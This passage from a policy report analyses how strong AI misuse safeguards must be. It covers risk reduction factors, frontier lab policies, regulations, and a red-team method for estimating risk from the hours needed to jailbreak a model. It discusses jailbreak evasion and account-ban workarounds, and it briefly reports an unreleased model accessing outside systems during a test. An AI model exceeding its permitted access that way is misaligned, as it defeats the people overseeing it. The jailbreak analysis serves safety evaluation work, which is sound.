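| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A factor of 900 is near the top of SIL 2. With ten times as many attempts, the required factor is 9,000, near the top of SIL 3. HSE's limit for 50 deaths leads to a factor of 45,000, which is in SIL 4.

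These comparisons concern only the size of the reduction. A safeguard that reduced risk by a factor of 900 would not meet the standard on that basis alone. An engineer who claims SIL 2 for a valve has a kind of evidence that no AI developer has. The association's calculations start from failure rates for each transmitter, processor and valve, which come from reliability data and product certificates.

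Even then, the result depends on the assumptions. In the association's example, three pressure sensors vote on whether the pressure is too high, and either of two valves can shut the pipe. The first calculation, which already allows for some common-cause failures, gives a reduction factor of 777. Adjusting that allowance for the number of redundant parts lowers the factor to 717. It falls to 295 if routine tests are also assumed to find only 90% of hidden faults in the sensors and 85% in the valves. The equipment is the same in all three calculations, and every result falls within SIL 2. Tests of AI safeguards also miss an unknown share of weaknesses.

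A single device need not supply the whole reduction. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* quotes the standard's definition of functional safety, which counts external protections and other technology alongside the electronic system. If suppliers of laboratory materials independently stopped nine-tenths of the added successes in the worked example, the safeguards on the model would need to reduce risk by a factor of 90 instead of 900. Developers could then meet the target with 99% coverage, which would not be enough otherwise. As with layers of safeguards, the combined reduction is smaller if the same people get past both the suppliers' checks and the model's safeguards.

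### Proposals for AI thresholds

AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds, which require a developer to add safety measures once a model has a certain ability, such as helping a novice through a particular kind of attack. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts these with risk thresholds, which specify how much harm, at what probability, is too much.

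Capability thresholds have a practical advantage because testers can evaluate a model's abilities more easily than its risk, which also depends on who misuses it. But a capability threshold only indicates when a developer needs safeguards, not how much those safeguards must reduce risk. A model that crosses the threshold might need its risk reduced by a factor of 10 or by a factor of 10,000.

Developers can use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note. In the worked example, a limit of 0.01 added successes across 1,000 attempts allows a model with no safeguards to raise the chance of success by at most 0.001 percentage points. A developer could set the capability threshold at test results that indicate an increase of that size. The example's unrestricted model raises the chance by 0.9 percentage points. This is 900 times the increase at the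 threshold, so safeguards must reduce the added risk by a factor of 900.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have called for thresholds tied more closely to harm. In 2025 Raman and colleagues argued that thresholds for intolerable AI risk should account for a range of threat scenarios and their possible impacts, and that capability tests alone are not enough. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues apply this argument to cyberattacks. They find that companies' thresholds typically are not based on specific threat models and that governments' thresholds are vague. They want thresholds to be quantitative, even where the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a threshold is near.

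They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a probability that depends on the ones leading into it. For phishing, the variables might include how convincing the messages are, how many an attacker can send and how many the filters stop. The network can combine test results, incident reports and expert estimates. New evidence about one variable also changes the estimates for the others.

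A simple example shows how this changes the required factor. Suppose analysts think 1,000 and 10,000 attempts a year are equally likely. The average is 5,500 attempts, which gives 49.5 added successes and a required factor of 4,950. The analysts then find a pattern in police records that is four times as likely if the true number is 1,000 as if it is 10,000. The probability of the lower number rises to 80%, the average falls to 2,800 attempts, and the required factor falls to 2,520. This is still almost three times the 900 that the lower number would require, because the remaining 20% chance of 10,000 attempts contributes 2,000 of the 2,800 in the average.

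Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a phishing case study and do not propose a definitive threshold. Their approach makes the assumptions visible and easy to revise, but someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable.

### Dividing a limit among developers

A threshold that applies to each model separately does not cap the total risk. Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, and the 1,000 attempts in the worked example divide evenly among them. Without safeguards, each model adds 0.9 successes a year. If a regulator allows each model 0.01, each developer needs to reduce its risk by a factor of only 90, but the ten models together add 0.1 successes a year, ten times what society was willing to accept. As more developers enter the market, each can meet the threshold with a weaker safeguard, and the total continues to rise.

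To hold the total at 0.01, the regulator has to divide it among the developers. With ten equal shares of 0.001, each developer again needs a reduction by a factor of 900. Equal shares are harder to justify when the developers differ in size. If one attracts 910 attempts and the other nine attract ten each, the large developer needs a factor of 8,190 and the small ones need 90. Shares in proportion to attempts would require a factor of 900 from every developer. But developers do not know how many attackers they have, and total traffic is a poor proxy for that number if attackers prefer products with weak safeguards.

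A regulator must also reserve part of the allowed risk for models that do not exist yet. The British aviation authority dealt with a similar problem by assuming 100 catastrophic failure conditions before anyone had counted them. A regulator could likewise assume a generous number of models, including old ones that stay on sale, and give each a small share.

Dividing the limit among developers doesn't work if some of them don't take part. If ten of the 1,000 attempts move to a model with no safeguards, they add 0.09 successes a year. That is nine times the limit for the whole of society, even if every other developer's safeguards are perfect.

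The comparison used to define added risk can also hide the problem. If ten equally capable, unrestricted models are available, withdrawing any one of them changes little, because attackers can use the other nine. Each developer could then report almost no added risk while the ten together add nine successes a year. Setting a shared budget therefore requires comparing the world with all the models to the world with none.

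Other industries have only partly solved this. The FAA wants catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is expected on any airliner the standard covers, but it judges compliance one aircraft type at a time. HSE applies its limit on accidents that kill 50 or more people to each major industrial activity, such as one company's site or a single pipeline. Fifty sites at the limit would together have such an accident about once a century.

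A separate risk limit for each site makes some sense for factories, since an explosion mainly harms the people nearby, and a second plant 200 miles away does not add to their risk. An epidemic reaches the same population whichever AI model helped to cause it. The case for a shared limit is therefore stronger for AI than for chemical plants, but nobody has set one. Jackson and colleagues found in January 2026 that no authoritative, universally accepted set of AI risk thresholds existed.

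### Objections to numerical thresholds

The number of attacks in the worked example is a guess. If the true number could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 a year, the required reduction factor could be from 90 to 9,000, which spans SIL 1 to SIL 3. The FAA accepts a calculated probability of catastrophic failure up to about three times its target, but estimates of misuse are far less precise than that.

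One reply is that a developer who releases a model without calculating a factor has still made a guess about attackers that outsiders cannot examine. This justifies publishing the assumptions, but not treating the result as exact. Regulators in other fields do not always insist on a number when the data are poor. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to determine their probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. HSE expects operators to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates show. An AI regulator could require some safeguards outright and use the estimated factor to decide whether a developer needs more.

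Attackers also adapt, which is a serious obstacle to borrowing methods from engineering. The association's calculations deal with random failures of hardware such as valves and sensors, and the FAA restricts its probability figures to hazards that are "statistically controllable". The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities even on mistakes by flight crews and mechanics, who are trying to keep the aircraft safe. People looking for jailbreaks are trying to make the safeguard fail, so a measured failure rate may not stay accurate.

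The target still holds despite this objection, because a society can decide how much risk may remain, whatever its source, without knowing how attackers will behave. But attackers adapt, so meeting the target once doesn't guarantee meeting it later. Jackson and colleagues describe how quickly the inputs to a risk estimate can change. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. By November, Anthropic had reported a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations on its own. Jackson and colleagues want analysts to update their estimates continuously, which suits such changes better than a certificate issued once at release.

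Another objection is that a limit on harm ignores benefits. A model that helps design vaccines may save more people than its misuse kills, and a strict threshold could keep it off the market. HSE notes that electricity kills people every year, at an individual risk of about one in a million, but saves many more through heating, light and medical equipment. Its framework allows for benefits below the upper limit, where people tolerate a risk for what they gain. Above the limit, an activity needs exceptional reasons to continue, because HSE puts fairness to those exposed ahead of total benefit. This answers the objection only if the limit is in the right place. If regulators set it too low, they also harm bystanders, who go without vaccines they needed.

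Finally, averages can make a catastrophic risk look acceptable. In a country of 60 million people, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 60,000 gives each person an average yearly risk of one in a million, which is at the edge of broadly acceptable by HSE's standard for individuals. HSE has a separate limit for accidents with many deaths, partly to catch such cases. The withdrawn HSE guidance extends that limit by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. On that assumption, an event that kills 60,000 people would be tolerable at most once in six million years, so a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is 6,000 times too high.

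Setting a limit for each level of severity is therefore better than setting one for average harm. But the required risk reduction factors soon exceed the top of the engineering scale. If each success in the worked example killed 500 people, the same rule would require a factor of 450,000, more than four times the maximum for SIL 4. The rule also comes from industrial accidents, which leave the surrounding society able to rebuild, so extending it to harms on a global scale is little more than a guess.

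When no available measure brings a risk down to a tolerable level, HSE considers a ban. British regulations of 1967, for example, banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure to it was so hard to control. The equivalent for AI would be to withhold the capability altogether. But HSE acknowledges that a ban doesn't fully solve the problem when a hazard is already widespread. Its example is asbestos, which workers still have to remove from old buildings before demolition.

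## What protection do company policies and laws demand today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on how strong their safeguards must be before they release a dangerous model. None of these policies gives a required reduction factor, like the 900 in the worked example. Instead, they use phrases such as "significant obstacles" and "sufficiently minimized". Most public rules call for developers to write, explain and follow their own standard.

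### How Anthropic interpreted its own standard

In 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger protection once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment standard, which called for measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company interpreted this requirement.

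Anthropic writes that a precise target for robustness is difficult to identify. There are no solid statistics on people making such weapons with the help of AI, so the company did not think it could confidently estimate the expected damage. It settled on a test that requires it to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build and use such a weapon, and to place "significant obstacles" in those paths.

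Anthropic worried most about misuse through a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. When the company first made its commitment, such jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them, and it saw its task as ending that. Its test therefore measured how much safeguards had improved from a very poor starting point, rather than how much risk remained.

Anthropic considered and rejected stricter readings of its policy that would have required it to block every path to harm, however unlikely, or to make its safeguards 100% effective. It pointed out that the policy also called for monitoring and rapid repair, which makes sense only if defences are expected to fail sometimes. It also argued that the downsides of extreme restrictions would outweigh their benefits. Anthropic was right to reject 100%, since even the strictest limit in the worked example,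 one added success in a thousand years, allows a few failures. But rejecting 100% doesn't settle whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% is enough.

The standard also had seven criteria that made it more specific. Red teams had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. The company had to fix jailbreaks quickly enough that the system did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. It also had to say in advance what evidence would show that risk was within the accepted range. The other criteria covered threat analysis, layered defences, trusted users and models hosted by partners.

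The criterion about advance evidence came closest to requiring a number. Anthropic responded by listing what it would monitor, including publicly available jailbreaks and leaked credentials, but did not specify how many jailbreaks would be unacceptable. It promised to investigate and correct any significant change within 30 days.

Anthropic did publish a forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. Suppose the model had no protection on those days and perfect protection on all others, and that attempts were spread evenly over the year. If jailbreaks were available as often as the forecast allows, the safeguards would reduce risk by a factor of only five to ten. Reducing risk by a factor of 900 would require limiting their availability to about ten hours a year.

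Anthropic had two reasons to expect a better result than this. It believed that an amateur would need help over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that worked for a day would be of limited use. The jailbreaks its testers had found also tended to make the model's answers worse. Both points are plausible, but the first would not hold if someone extracted a detailed plan in one sitting and carried it out without further help. Anthropic said it could not confidently judge how likely that was, and it left such cases out of its main analysis.

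The report is stricter in one respect than it first appears, because Anthropic measured added harm against a world in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. A rival's newer model therefore does not make Anthropic's own contribution look smaller. A shared limit for all developers would need a similar comparison.

### What changed in version 3 of Anthropic's policy

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place before deploying a model that had crossed the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment behind this rule, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not implement adequate protections in time.

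Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations by itself, because the total risk depends on what every developer does.

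The recommendations replace the old standard with a "strong argument" that the developer should make. For models that could help someone produce known types of chemical or biological weapon, the argument is that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making it would probably require a strong case that nobody can easily keep a jailbreak working reliably over time.

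The standard for safeguards rises with the strength of the attacker. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, Anthropic recommends safeguards that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to defeat reliably. For models that could automate AI research, the argument that the safeguards are adequate should also cover teams backed by the most capable states. A developer can use these descriptions to choose its red teams, since a test with amateurs provides little evidence about how safeguards would perform against a state-backed team. The descriptions do not specify how unlikely an attacker's success has to be.

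Anthropic's plans for itself are more concrete than the industry recommendation but in places less demanding. For known types of weapon, it promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation, but does not guarantee this. For new types of weapon, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. The industry recommendation is for protections that are harder for a well-funded team to defeat, and extending a filter to more subjects does not by itself achieve that.

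The company also stopped listing the specific controls that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and says that outside bodies should ideally judge whether each one is adequate.

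A dispute in November 2026 showed how much deciding whether models have crossed a threshold depends on judgment. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told US securities regulators it had met its threshold for automated AI research, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen from current ones. Five days earlier, the evaluation organization METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

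The threshold concerns the speed of AI research, but reaching it also triggers the recommendation about state-backed attackers. Anthropic must follow that recommendation only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. A company can therefore announce that the strictest safeguards are called for without being required to have them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, the same test applies during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model.

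The framework covers procedure in more detail than the meaning of "sufficiently". Staff describe the safeguards and the evidence for them in a Safeguards Report. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leaders on whether it is safe to deploy. The group must estimate residual risk, but the test sets no limit to compare the estimate with. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new framework better than the old one, but also argues that its sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little. The framework also lets OpenAI consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival has already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported.

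In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards, but the framework let OpenAI decide how much stronger they had to be. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers fuller access to the model's cyber abilities.

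OpenAI was already revising its rules by then. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework after one of its unreleased models had gained access to outside systems during a test. By November the company had introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays acceptably low. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews at the stages of research, use by employees and release to the public. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its protections are together sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

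OpenAI says it has held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A standard without a numerical threshold can therefore delay a release. But outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to the next model.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also relies on safety cases. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", staff must argue that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the argument before general release. Like its competitors, Google DeepMind doesn't attach a probability to "acceptable".

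### Laws and official guidance

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed of the public standards. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. A company that signs must set criteria for deciding whether each large-scale risk is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and a safety margin for uncertainty. The company may not release a model if its risks are unacceptable by these criteria. Its safeguards must also withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks.

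The code comes closer to requiring a number than any of the company policies, because its tiers must be measurable, meaning that a model can be shown to have reached them. But the developer chooses where the tiers lie and may define them entirely by capabilities, so they have the same limits as other capability thresholds.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess such risks and apply safeguards. The state can fine companies that break their own framework.

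The British limit for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) adds a maximum frequency of one accident in 5,000 years. California's statute gives only the size of the harm, so a developer can use it to decide which disasters to consider, but not how unlikely its safeguards must make them.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The legislature originally passed a version that banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a qualitative legal standard that a court could have applied. The final version follows California's approach more closely and relies on frameworks that developers write for themselves.

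GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. The companies thus helped shape the standards that now apply to them, and they still supply most of the content. They can also keep their legal commitments separate from their more ambitious ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document that explains how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond current law and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework.

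In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's view that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. Significant parts of the state laws may not last, since Anthropic has shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override them.

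Official guidance covers methods in more detail but isn't binding. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) is a second public draft from January 2025, written partly to carry out an executive order that President Trump revoked that month. The draft sets out seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it. Developers may pursue them in whatever way they consider appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

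The institute says it does not set a stricter test because safeguards are often brittle and few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate under real conditions. It also limits the guidance to marginal risk. Measuring that risk one model at a time can hide the combined risk from several similar models.

Britain's AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. Under these principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they must stop, and describes the safeguards it will use. It then gathers evidence, plans how it will keep checking after release, and explains why all of this is sufficient. The institute lets the developer set the requirement, but stating it before testing makes it harder to weaken after a bad result.

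| Standard | Kind of test | Who decides whether safeguards pass |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Qualitative: a "strong argument" | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Qualitative: risks "sufficiently minimized" | Company leaders, overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Qualitative: risks at an acceptable level | A governance body within the company |
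| EU Code of Practice | Process, with measurable criteria that the developer sets | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Process, with a numerical definition of catastrophe | The developer, whom the state can fine for breaking its own framework |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Voluntary process | The developer |
| UK principles | Voluntary process | The developer |

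### Should the bar be a number?

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to repeat its tests every three months and to leave a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would give warning well before a larger model became dangerous. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer.

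The company then relaxed both rules. It lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. It dropped the fixed buffer because its methods could not support confident predictions of that kind. The buffer's figure of six was falsely precise, because nobody could measure the quantity it described. A regulator who required a 900-fold reduction in risk today would face the same problem, since no developer could show that it had achieved a 900-fold reduction rather than a 300-fold one.

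But the numbers also made the failures visible. Anthropic could not have reported being three days late if its policy had only told it to test "regularly". A company whose risks must be "sufficiently minimized" can always say that they are, and critics have no agreed threshold for disputing the claim. AI Lab Watch's objection to OpenAI's framework applies to any standard this vague.

A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by setting numerical limits on things it can measure. Anthropic's forecast about public jailbreaks could serve as one such limit. If working jailbreaks were available on more than 10% of days in a quarter, the company would have to tighten its safeguards or restrict the model. It could apply this rule without estimating how many people want to build weapons. Following the rule would not show that the remaining risk was acceptable, but outsiders could see when the company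 had broken it.

Comparisons are another way to set a standard that a company can fail. Anthropic aimed to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for reporting them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. However, Anthropic wrote the test, ran it and graded the result, and a system that finds more jailbreaks than bounty participants do may still miss many.

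Who judges compliance may matter as much as how the rule is worded. The phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" also contains no number, yet it binds British factory owners because a regulator and the courts decide whether they have complied. The company that wants to release the model makes most of the decisions in the table. A numerical limit would not fix this if the company also chose the assumptions behind the calculation, because it could meet the limit by assuming fewer attackers, without improving its safeguards.

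## How can safeguard tests be turned into an estimate of risk?

Developers can measure how hard their safeguards are to bypass, but neither company policies nor laws specify how to convert the result into a level of risk. Clymer and colleagues show one way to do this in their example safety case. Red teams measure how many hours the safeguards add to an attacker's work, and a mathematical model then estimates how much less likely attackers are to succeed in the time they are willing to spend.

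The developer in the example runs an AI assistant on its own computers and worries about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It wants to show that the expected harm the assistant adds per year is below a threshold the developer has set.

### Measuring the hours it takes to evade safeguards

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents each stage of a harmful project. The developer withholds this set from the staff who build the safeguards, so they can't tune the safeguards to the test. Each red teamer then tries to get the model to fulfill as many of the requests as possible. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the answer the model would give without safeguards). For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent.

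The test is useful only if the red team is at least as capable and determined as real novices. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of defeating safeguards and pay them a bonus for success. The contractors should not own shares in the company, because they could lose money if their work delayed a release. They may also start with the easiest requests, although a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

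Account bans need a separate test. The developer doesn't actually ban its red teamers during the main test, because they would then spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. Instead, it tells them when the system would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try. Suppose a red teamer gets 20 requests fulfilled in 40 hours and would have lost three accounts in that time. If replacing an account takes 15 hours, the developer records 85 hours instead of 40.

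The developer then combines the individual curves into an estimate of how long it takes to get a given number of requests fulfilled. If evading the safeguards takes longer than the assistant's help would save, a novice gains nothing by trying, and no further calculation is needed. In less clear cases, the developer needs to calculate how the time spent on evasion affects the novice's chance of success.

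### The formulas

The calculation uses the following quantities. Red-team tests supply only one of them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Expert judgment |
| T | Time an attacker spends on an attempt, which varies between attackers | Expert judgment |
| f(t) | Probability density of T, showing how common each length of time t is | Expert judgment |
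| p₀(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the assistant | Expert judgment |
| p₁(t) | The same chance with an unrestricted assistant | Capability tests and expert judgment |
| p₂(t) | The same chance with a safeguarded assistant | Calculated from p₁, Q and E |
| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per hour to an unrestricted assistant | Capability tests and expert judgment |
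| r | Number of requests fulfilled so far | Takes every value in turn |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled | Red-team tests |

The expected harm per year without the assistant is:

*R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt*

The integral covers every length of time from zero upward. It gives the average chance of success across all attackers, with each length of time weighted by how common it is. The expected harm with the safeguarded assistant has the same form:

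*R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt*

The added risk that remains, U, is the difference between the two:

*U = R₂ − R₀*

The formula for R₀ here corrects an apparent misprint. The published version uses p₁, the success curve for the unrestricted assistant, where the paper's definitions require p₀. With p₁, U would compare the safeguarded assistant with the unrestricted one and would be negative whenever the safeguards worked.

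The remaining equation converts evasion time into a lower chance of success:

*p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)*

An attacker who makes Q requests an hour to an unrestricted assistant needs r/Q hours to make r requests. Safeguards add E(r) hours. Clymer and colleagues assume that after r requests the attacker has made the same progress, and has the same chance of success, with or without safeguards. For example, an attacker might make one request an hour and have a 0.5% chance of success after 200 hours with an unrestricted assistant. If evading the safeguards adds 300 hours to those 200 requests, the attacker needs 500 hours to reach the same 0.5% chance.

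### How extra hours reduce harm

The worked example from earlier sections can show the effect. Of 1,000 attempts a year, one succeeds without AI and ten succeed with an unrestricted model. Suppose that 500 of the attackers are willing to spend 200 hours each, 400 will spend 500 hours, and 100 will spend 1,000 hours. Every 100 hours of work gives an attacker a 0.25% chance of success with an unrestricted model and a 0.025% chance without AI. These invented figures produce the same totals of ten successes with the model and one without.

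Suppose also that an attacker has to spend a fixed number of hours finding a jailbreak, after which the model answers everything. Attackers who can't find one in the time they have, or who would do better without one, work without AI. The table gives the expected number of successes per year.

| Hours needed to find a jailbreak | From 500 people with 200 hours | From 400 people with 500 hours | From 100 people with 1,000 hours | Total | Added by AI |
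|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 4.00 | 2.25 | 7.50 | 6.50 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| 600 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 900 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 (public jailbreak) | 2.49 | 4.99 | 2.50 | 9.98 | 8.98 |

A 300-hour barrier reduces the added risk from nine successes to three. It stops the model from helping the least patient half of the attackers, but the most patient tenth lose less than a third of their successes. In the last row, somebody has published a jailbreak that anyone can find in an hour. The safeguards then barely reduce the added risk, however long the jailbreak originally took to discover.

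The risk reduction factor at 300 hours is 9 ÷ 3, or 3, and at 600 hours it is 12. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply both numbers in this division, so they cancel out. A developer can therefore estimate how much its safeguards reduce risk without knowing how many attackers there are. It still needs to know that number to work out how much reduction is required.

The barrier would have to be about 896 hours to reach the factor of 900 from the earlier example. That figure depends heavily on the most persistent attackers. If ten of the 1,000 attackers were willing to spend 2,000 hours, a 900-hour barrier would leave about 0.23 added successes a year, more than 20 times the limit of 0.01. Experts have little evidence about how long such people would keep trying.

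Average evasion times can also be misleading. Suppose half the attackers in every group already know a jailbreak and the other half need 600 hours to find one. The average is 300 hours, for which the table gives three added successes, but the true figure is about 4.9. A developer should therefore use the full distribution of its red team's results, including the fastest member's.

### If a universal jailbreak suddenly appears

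A published jailbreak can quickly make the pre-release estimate out of date, so Clymer and colleagues add three rules. The developer must release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It must keep red teaming after release, with a team that also watches for jailbreaks other people have found. If the estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

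To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulate the worst case. Attackers begin their projects on random dates, and their chances of success grow slowly because the safeguards are working. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone. Each attacker then continues from the point they have reached, progressing as fast as they would with an unrestricted assistant. The researchers record the rate of successful attacks each day and average the results over many runs.

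In their example, risk starts to rise soon after the jailbreak appears but takes three months to cross the threshold. It rises gradually because the projects take a long time, and someone a tenth of the way through still has most of the work to do. An earlier section calculated that a month-long jailbreak added 0.75 successes, but it assumed that each attempt that month had unrestricted help from beginning to end. The simulation is more realistic for long projects.

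A one-month response fits within three months, but the month begins only when the developer notices the problem. If attackers shared a jailbreak privately for ten weeks before the developer learned of it, a one-month repair would come too late. Attackers also keep the answers they have collected, so a repair slows their remaining work but doesn't undo their progress. The three-month figure comes from illustrative inputs, so a developer would have to run the simulation with its own.

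The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not change how many people attempt misuse or when they start. This is probably its least realistic assumption, since people may rush to use a working jailbreak. The simulation further assumes that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves exactly like an unrestricted one, and that an attacker's rate of progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they are using.

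### Assumptions that fail for fast harms

The main risk calculation relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Making them conservative is hardest for harms that need only a few answers from the model or a few days of work.

| Assumption | If the harm needs few requests or little time |
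|---|---|
| An attempt can succeed only if the attacker spends at least two weeks on it | Fails outright |
| A fixed number of attempts take place each year, spread evenly | Doubtful, because an easy project may attract more people |
| Each attempt is independent of the others | Fails if attackers share a jailbreak, and the developer has little time to repair it |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Doubtful, because one answer may supply something the attacker could never have worked out |
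| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | Fails if they ask only for the one or two answers they need most |
| Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more | Fails if they can collect everything in one session |

The limit on useful answers per day determines how much a short-lived jailbreak helps an attacker. Experts in the example judge that a novice benefits from no more than three answers a day, so a jailbreak that the developer repairs within a day provides at most three useful answers. If an attacker could use 60 answers at once, the same jailbreak might provide all the help the project needs.

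Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is difficult to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm. They also leave open how to handle harms that happen too fast for a developer to respond. Their method therefore suits a novice's months-long biological project much better than many kinds of cyberattack or fraud.

A developer can't solve these problems just by making every assumption pessimistic. If it multiplies three inputs and overstates each by a factor of three, it overstates the risk by a factor of 27. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative estimates "risk 'crying wolf'" and burden developers unnecessarily.

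### How much do models help novices?

Even a perfect measurement of how long it takes to evade safeguards is of limited use unless we know how much the unrestricted model raises an attacker's chance of success. In biology, there is little evidence about this.

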